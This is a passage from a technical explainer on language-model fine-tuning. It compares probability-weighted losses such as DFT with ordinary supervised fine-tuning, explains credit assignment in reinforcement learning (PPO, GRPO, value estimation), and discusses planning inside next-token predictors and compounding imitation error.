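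Weighting tokens by the model's probability predates DFT. Pang and He's GOLD, from *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021), treats imitation as reinforcement learning on a fixed dataset. Its importance weight should be the model's probability divided by the demonstrator's, but the demonstrator's probability is unknown. GOLD assumes it is a constant, $1/N$ for $N$ demonstrations, which makes the weight proportional to the model's probability. Wu and colleagues consider this assumption restrictive, and DFT reaches a similar weight without it. They also cite a 2020 imitation-learning method that weights each demonstrated action by an earlier policy's confidence in it, on the theory that hard-to-predict actions are often mistakes. Focal loss, which is common in image recognition, instead reduces the weight on examples the model already predicts well.

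### Where probability weighting helps and hurts

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned five base models on 100,000 examples from NuminaMath-CoT, a collection of mathematics problems with worked solutions. They tested each model on the five benchmarks and averaged accuracy over 16 sampled answers per problem:

| Model | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.19 | 3.24 | 4.65 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 |
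| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64 | 9.82 | 18.15 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 |

The gains are large and consistent, but the way the answers were sampled may inflate them. Wu and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, whereas lower temperatures sharpen them. The match objective pushes the model toward concentrated distributions, and a concentrated policy makes fewer random errors at temperature 1 even if its preferred answers are no better. Gan and colleagues compared SFT and DFT on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with the same amount of data from the same collection, but sampled at temperature 0.5. DFT's lead on the AMC 2023 competition was 5 points, compared with 19 in the original experiment, and its 8-point lead on Minerva Math disappeared. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the set-ups may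 differ in other ways, but it suggests that a good part of DFT's advantage comes from sharper probabilities.

The trained models' token probabilities fit this explanation. Wu and colleagues found that SFT raised probabilities fairly evenly across the training set, while DFT moved them toward both extremes. The tokens DFT left least probable were mostly punctuation and words such as "the" and "let". When several phrasings are acceptable, a match reward favours one and leaves the others improbable. Noise in the data may also explain part of DFT's lead. On the 1.5B model, that lead fell from 13.6 points to 9.0 when training used three passes over cleaner solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

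Li and colleagues compared DFT with three other weighting rules, EAFT, ProFit and TALR. The table gives each method's average score for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same five benchmarks. Ordinary SFT here uses LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small matrix added to each layer.

| Method | Weight on the observed token's loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT with LoRA | 1 | 21.93 |
| EAFT | Entropy of the model's 20 most probable tokens, scaled to at most 1 | 22.73 |
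| ProFit | 1 if $\pi$ is above a threshold, otherwise 0 | 34.44 |
| TALR | A power of $\pi$, with a minimum weight | 35.77 |
| DFT | $\pi$ | 37.52 |

EAFT reduces the weight on tokens where the model is confident, including improbable tokens that conflict with its prediction. It keeps a high weight on improbable tokens where the model is uncertain. The other three rules reduce the weight on improbable tokens in both cases, and only those three made much difference. This counts against the idea that the benefit comes mainly from reducing the weight on tokens that conflict with confident predictions.

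Reducing the weight on improbable tokens is harmful when those tokens contain information the model has to learn. On Natural Questions, a set of factual queries that people typed into a search engine, Wu and colleagues report that SFT raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, while DFT lowered it to 30.14%. Tokens that state a fact the model hasn't learned have low probability, so DFT hardly trains on them. *Beyond Log Likelihood* similarly reports that match-like objectives did worse than cross-entropy when the model was weak.

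Other results are harder to fit into that pattern. Gan and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct, a version already trained to follow instructions, and both methods made it worse at mathematics. Its average score on six benchmarks fell from 36.0 to 34.4 with SFT and to 32.4 with DFT. The base version of the same model started from a much lower score and improved with DFT. On the HumanEval programming benchmark, Wu and colleagues found that DFT scored 4 to 13 points higher than SFT for all three models they tried. In Li and colleagues' tests, DFT scored 2.6 points higher than SFT for one model but 1.0 and 5.7 points lower for two others. A model's starting score evidently doesn't determine which loss works better. The probabilities of the tokens it has to learn may be a better guide.

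Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, attribute DFT's failures to drift. DFT gives more weight to demonstrations to which the model already assigns high probability. Training on them raises their probability, which raises their weight further. The model thus learns from a shrinking part of the data while moving away from its starting point.

Their analysis uses the inequality $u \ge 1 + \log u$. Let $\pi$ be the probability of a reference response and $q$ some fixed positive number. Setting $u = \pi/q$ gives

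$$\pi \ge q\left(1 + \log \frac{\pi}{q}\right).$$

The right-hand side is a weighted log-likelihood plus a constant, so raising it raises a lower bound on the match probability. If $q$ equals the current value of $\pi$, the two sides are equal and have the same slope at that point, and the method is whole-response DFT. Zhu and colleagues prove that DFT's bound is tighter than SFT's whenever the demonstrations differ in probability. But the theorem concerns whole-response weights, which did not improve Wu and colleagues' model, so it can't explain why token-level DFT improves mathematics scores.

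The proposed remedy, Anchored SFT, adds a penalty of $\lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{base}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$ at each prefix, with $\lambda = 0.05$. The penalty grows when training takes probability away from tokens that were likely under the original model. In the three-token example, if the anchor is the current policy, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the penalty moves the best policy from (1, 0, 0) to about (0.935, 0.046, 0.019). The policy no longer puts all its probability on A, but with $\lambda = 0.05$ it is still far more concentrated than the data.

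Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B on medical exam questions and averaged accuracy over three medical tests. The score before training was 31.38:

| Training examples | SFT | SFT with the anchor | DFT | Anchored SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 33.37 | 30.95 | 29.19 | 42.03 |
| 30,000 | 36.02 | 31.33 | 33.14 | 42.01 |
| 100,000 | 35.71 | 31.85 | 38.06 | 39.98 |

DFT hurt performance on the smallest set, and its measured divergence from the base model was high. But it overtook SFT on the largest set, so DFT doesn't always do badly on "knowledge-intensive" tasks. The anchor alone made SFT worse at every size, so it helps only in combination with DFT's weights. In mathematics, with Qwen2.5-7B, the anchor added 1.4 points to DFT's average with 10,000 examples, nothing with 30,000, and 3.7 points with 100,000.

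### Reward shaping during pretraining

*Diversity or Precision?*, by a separate team, makes a much milder change and applies it from the start of pretraining. The reward for the observed token becomes

$$r_{\mathrm{pos}} = \mathrm{sg}\left[\left(\frac{1}{\pi(y_t)}\right)^{(1 - \pi(y_t))^\beta}\right].$$

With $\beta = 0$ the exponent is 1, which gives ordinary cross-entropy. A negative $\beta$ raises the exponent above 1 and so increases the reward, while a positive $\beta$ reduces it. The team tested $\beta = -0.25$ and $\beta = 0.5$. Dividing the new reward by $1/\pi$ gives the factor by which each setting multiplies the cross-entropy update:

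| Probability of the observed token | $\beta = -0.25$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.14 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 1.09 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

Like DFT, $\beta = -0.25$ shifts relative weight away from the rarest tokens, but by far less. A token with probability 0.5 gains about 13% in weight relative to one with probability 0.01, whereas under DFT it gains a factor of 50. The optimum also stays close to the data frequencies. In the three-token example, these are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and training with $\beta = -0.25$ would settle at about (0.608, 0.298, 0.094).

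This milder weighting matters in pretraining because an untrained model spreads its probability over a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 tokens. DFT would give nearly every observed token a weight of around 0.00001, with larger weights for whichever tokens happened to gain probability early. With $\beta = -0.25$, improbable tokens keep almost their full cross-entropy update.

The team also gave rewards to tokens that did not occur in the text, depending on whether they were among the model's 100 most probable. One setting gave +0.1 to the wrong tokens in this group, to preserve plausible alternatives. Another gave −0.1 to those outside it, to suppress unlikely tokens. These rewards are distinctive because they depend on the ranking. A uniform penalty on every wrong token would only act as a baseline, as in *One-Token Rollout*.

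The team pretrained five models on 500 billion tokens each. Three of them continued through 100 billion tokens of "mid-training" with more reasoning material, then reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checkable answers. One of these three had 4 billion parameters, and the other two were sparse models with 10 and 20 billion, of which only a fraction is active for each token. The team used the altered loss in pretraining and mid-training, so that the results of reinforcement learning would show which starting distribution was most useful.

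Final perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy loss, was similar under all settings, but $\beta = -0.25$ produced lower entropy. Setting $\beta = -0.25$ did not improve the smallest model, which has 1 billion parameters. Its final average over 19 benchmarks was 31.41 with $\beta = -0.25$, 31.55 with cross-entropy and 31.08 with $\beta = 0.5$. These differences are too small to interpret.

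The team reports that performance scaled better with model size at $\beta = -0.25$, and that this setting consistently beat cross-entropy during mid-training. In reinforcement learning, the 4- and 10-billion-parameter models that began with $\beta = -0.25$ did better than those that began with $\beta = 0.5$ on average accuracy, majority voting and the chance of at least one correct answer in 64 attempts. The tail penalty also did well, especially on the 10-billion-parameter model.

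Models trained with $\beta = 0.5$ lost their entropy early in reinforcement learning, and their responses became much shorter, although one might expect a more varied starting model to explore better. The team concludes that precision helps exploration. This rests on a comparison of two settings of one formula, and the more precise setting has a less clear advantage over plain cross-entropy than over $\beta = 0.5$.

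### Reversing an update

DFT and the other weighting rules multiply the update for an observed token by a non-negative number. Li and colleagues point out that this can never lower the token's logit. If C occurs in the three-token example and its loss has weight $w$, the update is $w \times (-0.5, -0.3, +0.8)$, so C's logit rises or, if $w$ is zero, stays the same. This holds even if C is an error in the worked solution.

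This limit also applies to the top-100 rewards in *Diversity or Precision?*, even though one of them is negative. The expected change in a token's logit is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. In all the tested settings, the observed token has the highest reward, so its logit always rises.

This limit applies to a token's direct effect on its own logits. All positions share the network's parameters, so an update for one token can still lower another observed token's probability, and training with different weights can produce quite different models. Li and colleagues therefore don't claim that reweighting makes unlearning impossible. Their result also doesn't cover losses that subtract the log-likelihood of bad tokens.

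Gan and colleagues' method, Group Fine-Tuning (GFT), obtains negative weights by scoring each response relative to a group. For each question, it collects eight responses: one expert solution, three from a 72-billion-parameter teacher and four from the model being trained. It subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If correct responses score 1 and wrong ones score 0, and five of the eight are correct, each correct response gets a weight of +0.77 and each wrong one gets −1.29. Training then lowers the probability of the wrong responses, including any correct steps in them, because the sign applies to the whole response. If all eight responses are correct, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from any of them, including the expert solution.

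GFT also multiplies each token's loss by $\pi$ when $\pi$ is below a threshold and by 1 otherwise. Gan and colleagues criticise DFT for suppressing the strong updates that new knowledge requires. But their best threshold was about 0.7, and below it GFT uses the same factor as DFT, so a token with a probability of 0.01 still has its loss multiplied by 0.01.

Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, GFT beat DFT by 5.2 points on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 5.0 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 0.5 on DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct and 8.0 on LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct. GFT used 10,000 questions with eight responses each, while DFT used 100,000 single examples. GFT also uses information about which answers are correct, which DFT lacks, so the comparison reflects a difference in information as well as in the loss. Removing the graded groups from GFT on the 1.5B model lowered its AMC 2023 score from 46.1 to 35.8, while removing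 the token factor lowered it only to 42.8. The groups evidently matter more, though this test doesn't separate the effect of the negative weights from the benefit of seeing several solutions.

Li and colleagues' own method, SCALE, needs no graded answers and makes its corrections after fine-tuning. It first runs ordinary SFT with LoRA. If a layer's original output is $Wh$ and fine-tuning adds $\Delta W h$, SCALE freezes both matrices and computes

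$$Wh + \lambda\, \Delta W h.$$

In SCALE, a small trained gate sets $\lambda$ separately for each layer component and token position. A value of 1 keeps the change that fine-tuning made to the layer's output, 0 removes it, a negative value reverses it, and a value above 1 exaggerates it. This change may combine the effects of many training tokens.

The gate learns by minimising the entropy of the model's predictions on the training responses, without using the observed tokens as targets. This assumes that helpful changes make the model more certain and harmful ones make it less so. Li and colleagues show that, in a case with one correct and one incorrect answer, lowering entropy strengthens the helpful changes if the model already leans toward the correct answer, but strengthens the harmful ones if it leans toward the incorrect answer. SCALE therefore tends, like DFT, to reinforce what the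 model already favours.

SCALE averaged 37.84 across the five mathematics benchmarks with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 43.60 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 36.57 with Qwen3-4B-Base. DFT averaged 32.81, 37.52 and 34.66. The SCALE scores are biased upward because Li and colleagues trained a gate for each of 42 ranges of $\lambda$ and reported the best result on the test benchmarks. When they repeated the 1.5B experiment with the range fixed at −6 to 3 and three random seeds, SCALE averaged 37.83 and DFT 32.31. A lucky training run is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, but the range still came from a search on the test benchmarks.

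The trained gates use reversal. On the 1.5B model, 39% of the values of $\lambda$ during generation were negative, and setting those to zero lowered the score from 37.05 to 20.10. But allowing reversal isn't enough by itself. When Li and colleagues trained the gate with cross-entropy instead of entropy, the model scored 16.17, barely above the 15.47 of plain LoRA. Reversal can also hurt performance. Setting the negative values to zero in one 7B model's gate raised its score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 49.80 to 52.64.

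## From one token to a whole response: horizon and credit assignment

DFT and similar rules change how much each token's loss counts, but the horizon stays at one token because a token's weight doesn't depend on anything that follows it. A one-token horizon is enough for imitating a source of text, since the mismatch between two distributions over whole responses splits exactly into next-token terms, but it can leave the most important decisions untrained when the aim is to succeed at a task.

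### Why imitation needs no credit assignment

Let $q(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the expert answers prompt $x$ with response $y$, and let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the model's probability. Both are products of token probabilities, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum:

$$\log \frac{q(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)} = \sum_t \log \frac{q(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}.$$

Averaging both sides over the expert's responses gives the chain rule for forward KL:

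$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim q}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

Here $s_t \sim q$ means that the expert writes the prefix. The model can't change how often each prefix appears, so changing its first-token probabilities doesn't affect any later term, and no token needs credit for later terms. If the model can represent the expert's distribution at every prefix, minimising each term separately also minimises the sum.

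*Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, 2024) shows that, for language models, minimising forward KL between whole responses gives the ordinary SFT objective. Sun also considers a forward KL that compares how often the expert and the model produce each partial response. An early token belongs to more partial responses than a late one, so the token losses in a four-token response are weighted 4:3:2:1. Sun suggests that this could help against errors that build up as the model writes. Like ordinary SFT, this version needs no credit assignment, because the weights depend only on position.

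Reverse KL has the same form, but the model writes the prefixes:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid x)\big) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim \pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

An early token now affects which later prefixes the model reaches, and therefore which later terms it pays for. The gradient shows this directly:

$$\nabla\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\sum_t \left(\sum_{k \ge t} \log \frac{\pi(y_k \mid s_k)}{q(y_k \mid s_k)}\right) \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

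This is a policy gradient (with the sign reversed, since KL is minimized) in which each token gets credit for its own log-ratio and those of all later tokens. Thinking Machines ran distillation with a discount factor of zero, which drops the later tokens' log-ratios.

Suppose the expert opens a two-token response with A 30% of the time and B 70%. The model can copy the expert perfectly after A, but some limitation leaves it with a divergence of 0.5 at the second token after B. Forward KL is still lowest when the model opens with A 30% of the time, because it weights the error after B by how often the expert chooses B. Under reverse KL, the model can reduce the effect of that error by choosing B less often. The best probability for each opening $a$ is proportional to $q(a)\,e^{-d(a)}$, where $q(a)$ is the expert's probability of choosing it and $d(a)$ is the divergence that follows. This gives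 41% for A and 59% for B.

### Imitation and reward in a two-token task

We keep the same expert. The first token now commits the response to a method for solving a problem, and the second token is the answer. The answer is right 90% of the time after A and 40% of the time after B. We hold these second-token probabilities fixed to isolate the effect of the first token. The expert's success rate is $0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.55$.

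A perfect imitator also opens with A 30% of the time and succeeds 55% of the time. More demonstrations would only make an imitator reproduce the 30% more accurately.

Now suppose a grader scores a right answer 1 and a wrong one 0, and both tokens get credit for the score. The value at the start is 0.55. Opening with A has an average return of 0.9 and opening with B has 0.4, so their advantages are +0.35 and −0.15. The expected update to each token's logit is its probability times its advantage, which is +0.105 for A and −0.105 for B. The advantages change with the policy, so when the model opens with A 90% of the time, the value is 0.85 and the advantages are +0.05 and −0.45. But A's advantage stays positive as long as the model has any chance of choosing B, so the policy moves towards always opening with A, which succeeds 90% of the time.

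With the same final score and a horizon of one, the opening token's return includes only its own immediate reward. That reward is zero for both A and B, so the opening gets no training signal. The success rate stays at 55% if the model began as a copy of the expert. (A model that began by opening with A half the time would stay there too, whereas imitation would pull it back to 30%.)

Developers can also use the outcome to choose the training data. If they keep only the expert's successful responses, 27 out of every 55 (49%) open with A. A model cloned from these would open with A at the same rate and, with the second token still held fixed, succeed about 65% of the time. The loss still has a one-token horizon, but the choice of examples uses information from the end of each response.

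### Dividing up a single score

A real learner doesn't know that the two openings lead to success rates of 90% and 40%. It has to estimate their effects from sampled responses, each with one score $R$. The basic estimator, REINFORCE, weights the gradient of the whole response's log-probability by the score minus a baseline:

$$(R - b)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) = (R - b) \sum_t \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t).$$

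Every token in the response gets the same weight. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this formulation simple and scalable but notes that it doesn't solve the token-level problem, since one final reward doesn't show which tokens of a long response were responsible for it. If the model opens with B and happens to reach the right answer, the update reinforces B along with the answer.

Giving every token equal credit is still correct on average. If responses that open with A average 0.9 and those that open with B average 0.4, training over many samples shifts probability from B to A. But the updates are noisy, because many tokens in a long response have no effect on the score, and each sample still raises or lowers their probabilities. These changes cancel out only over enough samples.

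Using the return-to-go, which leaves out rewards from before the token, doesn't reduce this noise, because an outcome reward comes only at the end.

Subtracting a baseline reduces the variance of the gradient estimate, but every token in a response still gets the same credit. With $b = 0.55$, each token in a successful response gets +0.45 and each token in a failed one gets −0.55.

A value function for prefixes can tell the tokens apart. The widely used algorithm proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the critic, to predict the return from each prefix. In the example, a perfect critic would predict 0.55 at the start, 0.9 after A and 0.4 after B. Appending a token is deterministic, and no token earns a reward before the end, so the advantage of any token except the last is just the change in predicted return:

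$$A(s_t, a_t) = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

For the last token, the actual score replaces $V(s_{t+1})$. The credits for the opening and the answer are then:

| Response | Baseline of 0.55 | Values of prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| A, right answer | +0.45, +0.45 | +0.35, +0.10 |
| A, wrong answer | −0.55, −0.55 | +0.35, −0.90 |
| B, right answer | +0.45, +0.45 | −0.15, +0.60 |
| B, wrong answer | −0.55, −0.55 | −0.15, −0.40 |

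In the right-hand column, the two credits always add up to the score minus 0.55. The critic divides this total between the two tokens, whereas the simple baseline gives each token the full amount. The average update to the logit of opening A is 0.105 in every case, but the variance of a single-response estimate is 0.146 without a baseline, 0.037 with the baseline of 0.55, and 0.008 with exact prefix values.

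A real critic predicts the return inexactly, and its errors bias the update. Practitioners therefore often combine the critic's prediction with some of the rewards that actually followed. Using more of those rewards adds information about the outcome but also increases variance, as *Averaging n-step Returns Reduces Variance in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. The most common compromise, the λ-return, mixes several lengths of lookahead and gives more credit to actions close in time to the outcome. *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Ramesh, He and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this rule may be too simple for complex environments, and studies hindsight methods, which are meant to identify the actions critical to an outcome however early they occurred. The λ-return's rule may be too simple for a long mathematical solution, for example, because the choice of method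 may come in the opening sentence, hundreds of tokens before the answer.

A critic also takes a lot of memory. Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Group-Normalized Implicit Value Optimization for Language Models* that PPO for language models typically keeps four models in memory: the policy, a frozen reference copy, the critic and the reward model. *DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the critic. Like GFT, GRPO scores each response relative to a group, but in GRPO the model being trained writes every response in the group.

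Suppose that in a group of four responses, one opens with A and is right, one opens with B and is right, and two open with B and are wrong. The average score is 0.5, so before any division by the standard deviation, the right responses get a weight of +0.5 and the wrong ones get −0.5. The B opening in the right response gets the same weight as the A opening, and B has a lower average weight only because the other two B responses failed. A related method uses the average of the *other* responses as each one's baseline, which gives weights of +0.67 and −0.67. Han and Hu prove that the first set of weights is always $(G-1)/G$ times the second for a group of $G$ responses, here 3/4, so a change in the learning rate can make up the difference. A group average therefore provides a baseline without a critic, but it still gives every token in a response the same weight.

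Sampling can be used to estimate the missing prefix values. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, the VinePPO method restarts generation from an intermediate prefix $K$ times and uses the average score as that prefix's value. VinePPO's developers reported better results than their own PPO baselines on two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and MATH. The computation required grows with both $K$ and the length of the response. Sampling eight continuations at each of 1,000 positions would take 8,000 continuations for a single response. Eight continuations also give only a rough estimate. If a prefix's true success rate is 40%, the standard error is 17 percentage points. The survey also notes that feeding the text back into the model can differ slightly from resuming the original computation, so the estimate applies only to generation restarted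 in this way.

Choi and colleagues try to get prefix values without a critic or extra continuations. They start from an objective that rewards success but penalises divergence from the old policy, with a temperature $\tau$ that sets the strength of the penalty. They define the value of a prefix as

$$V(x, y_{<t}) = \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{R/\tau} \mid x, y_{<t}\big],$$

where the old policy writes the continuation, and prove that the best policy multiplies the old probability of each prefix by $e^{V}$, up to a constant. In the two-token example with $\tau = 1$, the values are 0.93 after A and 0.52 after B, and the best policy opens with A 39% of the time instead of 30%. Their method cuts a group of responses at a random step and trains the policy so that its relative gains in probability on the resulting prefixes match the responses' relative scores. They report higher rewards than standard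 methods on text generation and reasoning tasks. A single sampled continuation still supplies the score for each prefix, so the method removes the critic but not the need for many samples.

It is easier to tell where a response went wrong when there is a correct answer to match it against, as there is in generative document retrieval but not in an open-ended essay. In generative document retrieval, a model writes a document's identifier token by token, and a wrong token early on can rule out the right document. *Token-Level Credit Assignment Optimization for Generative Document Retrieval* (2026) describes an earlier method that scores each position by how much of the correct identifier the model has matched, and uses the correctness of the prefix to control the gradients for later tokens.

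### When token-level and response-level updates coincide

Choi and colleagues criticise methods that treat a whole response as one action for hiding the sequential structure of language. But for REINFORCE on fresh samples, giving $R - b$ to the whole response produces exactly the same update as giving it to each token. Detail is lost because every token gets the same weight, so treating each token as an action recovers it only if the weights also differ between tokens.

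The two levels do come apart when a different policy generated the responses. This happens routinely because developers reuse responses for several updates, and because the software that generates text often computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that produced the response. A response-level correction multiplies the gradient by

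$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} = \prod_t \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\hat\pi(y_t \mid s_t)},$$

while a token-level correction multiplies each token's term by that token's ratio alone. If every ratio is 1.01 in a 1,000-token response, the product is about 21,000, so one response can dominate the whole batch. The token-level ratios stay near 1.

Han and Hu show that the more stable token-level correction optimises a different objective. The response-level correction gives an unbiased estimate of the true gradient. The token-level correction accounts for changes in the model's choices at each prefix, but not for changes in how often the model reaches that prefix. The resulting approximation is reliable only while the old and new policies are close, which is why PPO limits each token's ratio to a narrow range. The two corrections give the same update when all the ratios are 1.

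### Does a horizon mean anything with only a final reward?

An exchange on the forum LessWrong raised this question about an early use of reinforcement learning on language models. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) had people compare summaries, trained a reward model to predict their preferences, and then trained a policy using the model's scores as the reward. The reward model gave each summary a single score.

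The blogger nostalgebraist questioned whether this had to be a reinforcement learning problem in the post *on learning to summarize*. Many errors seem to be in particular tokens. If a model writes "Paris, the capital of Canada", an annotator could mark "Canada" as the mistake, and training could lower its probability directly. Nostalgebraist considers it needlessly convoluted to compress this judgement into a score for the whole text and then use reinforcement learning to recover it. OpenAI's approach makes the most sense if people can't make the relevant judgements token by token.

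A commenter replied that the proposal sounded like OpenAI's method with a horizon of 1. Nostalgebraist objected that OpenAI's set-up had no horizon as such, because every episode had a fixed length and the reward came only at the end. The commenter used "horizon" to mean the number of steps over which to assign credit. In the commenter's view, OpenAI had set it to the length of the text, and the proposal only required changing it to 1.

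Nostalgebraist answered, and the commenter agreed, that a short horizon makes sense only with intermediate rewards. When there is only a final reward, one can formally define a horizon shorter than the episode, but there is no reason to. With a 20-token summary and a horizon of 5, the first 15 tokens would get no credit. With a horizon of 1, the policy would match the initial language model until the last token, which would get credit for the entire score.

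The two-token task shows why. If the grader scores only the answer, cutting the horizon from two tokens to one removes the signal for the opening. If the grader also scores the opening, giving 0.9 to A and 0.4 to B, a learner with a horizon of one moves to A just as the two-step learner did. But those scores already include the consequences of each opening, so the grader has done the credit assignment in advance. That is easy for "Canada", which is wrong whatever comes next, but much harder for the first line of a proof, whose quality depends on what the model can do with it. Nostalgebraist's proposal therefore works well for correcting local errors but poorly for choosing a method.

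A discount factor has the same effect, but more gradually. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a single reward at the end of 1,000 tokens, the first token's return is about 0.00004 times that reward.

### How much information a label carries

Imitation also gives the learner more information per response. A pass/fail score carries at most one bit, and less when the result is predictable. It carries 0.99 bits on average at a success rate of 55%, but only 0.08 at 1%. A group of eight scored responses can supply at most eight bits. A demonstration labels every token, and each label carries $-\log_2 \pi(y_t \mid s_t)$ bits, which is the cross-entropy loss measured in bits. In the earlier three-token vocabulary, the average loss of 0.938 is 1.35 bits, so a thousand tokens like these would carry about 1,350 bits.

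This comparison exaggerates the advantage of demonstrations. Most of those 1,350 bits reflect the unpredictability of the text, which training cannot remove. The part due to the model's error is the forward KL of 0.040 nats per token, or about 58 bits per thousand tokens, which is still far more than one bit.

The two signals also differ in what they give information about. In the two-token task, the expert's opening carries 0.88 bits, but none of them concern which opening works better. The score carries 0.99 bits, of which about 0.17 concern the opening (the mutual information between the opening and the result), and the rest depend on how the answer happened to turn out. Imitation thus gives much more information about what experts write than an outcome score gives about what succeeds, which is one reason to start with imitation and apply reinforcement learning afterwards.

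### Planning inside a next-token predictor

A one-token horizon limits which consequences of a token the training signal can include, but the network can still learn to compute information at one position that helps it predict later tokens. In a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, the network computes internal vectors called activations at every position, and the computation at later positions can use them through a mechanism called attention. The loss on a later token therefore depends on earlier activations, and training adjusts the earlier computation to reduce that loss.

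Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, make this explicit by imagining that each position $i$ has its own copy $\theta_i$ of the parameters. If $\ell_j$ is the expected loss at position $j$, the full gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = \sum_i \Big( \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_i + \sum_{j > i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j \Big).$$

The inner sum trains the computation at position $i$ to help with later predictions. This is a form of credit assignment, but it assigns credit to earlier computations rather than to earlier choices of token. In the two-token task, the network could learn to work out the answer while predicting the opening, because this would make the second token easier to predict. It would still open with A 30% of the time, since its prediction of the opening has to match the expert's.

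A transformer's activations might contain information about later tokens for two reasons. Wu and colleagues use "pre-caching" for features the network computes because they will be useful later, even if they don't help with the current token. "Breadcrumbs" are features that help with the current token and also turn out to be useful later. To separate the two, Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" transformers, in which each position could read the activations at earlier positions but its loss could not adjust them. If ordinary training does much better than myopic training, pre-caching is important.

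Their synthetic task makes pre-caching valuable. At each of 64 positions, the model sees a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. The target is

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\, x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\, x_n.$$

The sine of the current number is useless for the current target but may help with any of the next ten. A network that computes each sine as the number arrives only has to add up ten stored results when the switch is on, whereas one that waits has to compute all ten sines at once. Wu and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers both ways. The table gives the loss divided by $p$, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1.26:

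| Chance that the switch is on | Myopic training | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.10 | 0.096 |
| 10% | 0.97 | 0.016 |
| 30% | 1.03 | 0.0030 |
| 100% | 1.26 | 0.0074 |

The myopic models did little better than always answering zero. In the models trained ordinarily, the sine of the current number could be read off the activations after the first layer, as we would expect if they were pre-caching. This held even at $p = 0.01$, where there is a 90% chance that none of the next ten positions will need a given sine. So a loss made up entirely of one-step predictions can produce computation that is useful only several steps later.

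In ordinary language, Wu and colleagues found much less pre-caching in models the size of GPT-2. The features that helped with the next token mostly helped with later tokens too. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models and was no longer negligible in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. Both models are very small by current standards, so the trend with size is more informative than the finding for GPT-2.

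*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measures how far ahead such information extends. It compresses a model's activations into a short code and estimates how much that code reveals about tokens the model will write later. On text generated from a formal grammar, the information declined steadily with distance, which suggests a plan for only the next few tokens. On a task that required looking further ahead, the code contained a comparatively large amount of information about distant tokens, even in models trained only on next-token prediction. The measurement can't distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs, because it doesn't show which loss put the information there. But the result is consistent with the synthetic experiment's evidence that next-token training can produce long-range computation when the data require it.

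## How errors add up when a cloned policy runs on its own output

Next-token training tests a model only at prefixes from the data, but during generation the model writes part of the prefix itself. If it makes an odd choice at token 20, every later token follows a prefix that may resemble nothing in the training set, so a low training loss is poor evidence that the model predicts well there. Researchers call the resulting build-up of mistakes compounding error or, for language models, exposure bias. How bad it gets depends on the sequence length, $H$, called the "horizon" in imitation learning.

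### From one slip to a quadratic cost

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the added loss from these mistakes by a quantity that grows with the square of the horizon. To derive the bound, suppose the expert always takes the same action in a given state, and each step has a loss between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability that the cloned policy disagrees with the expert in the states the expert reaches at step $t$, and let $\epsilon$ be the average of $\epsilon_t$ over the $H$ steps.

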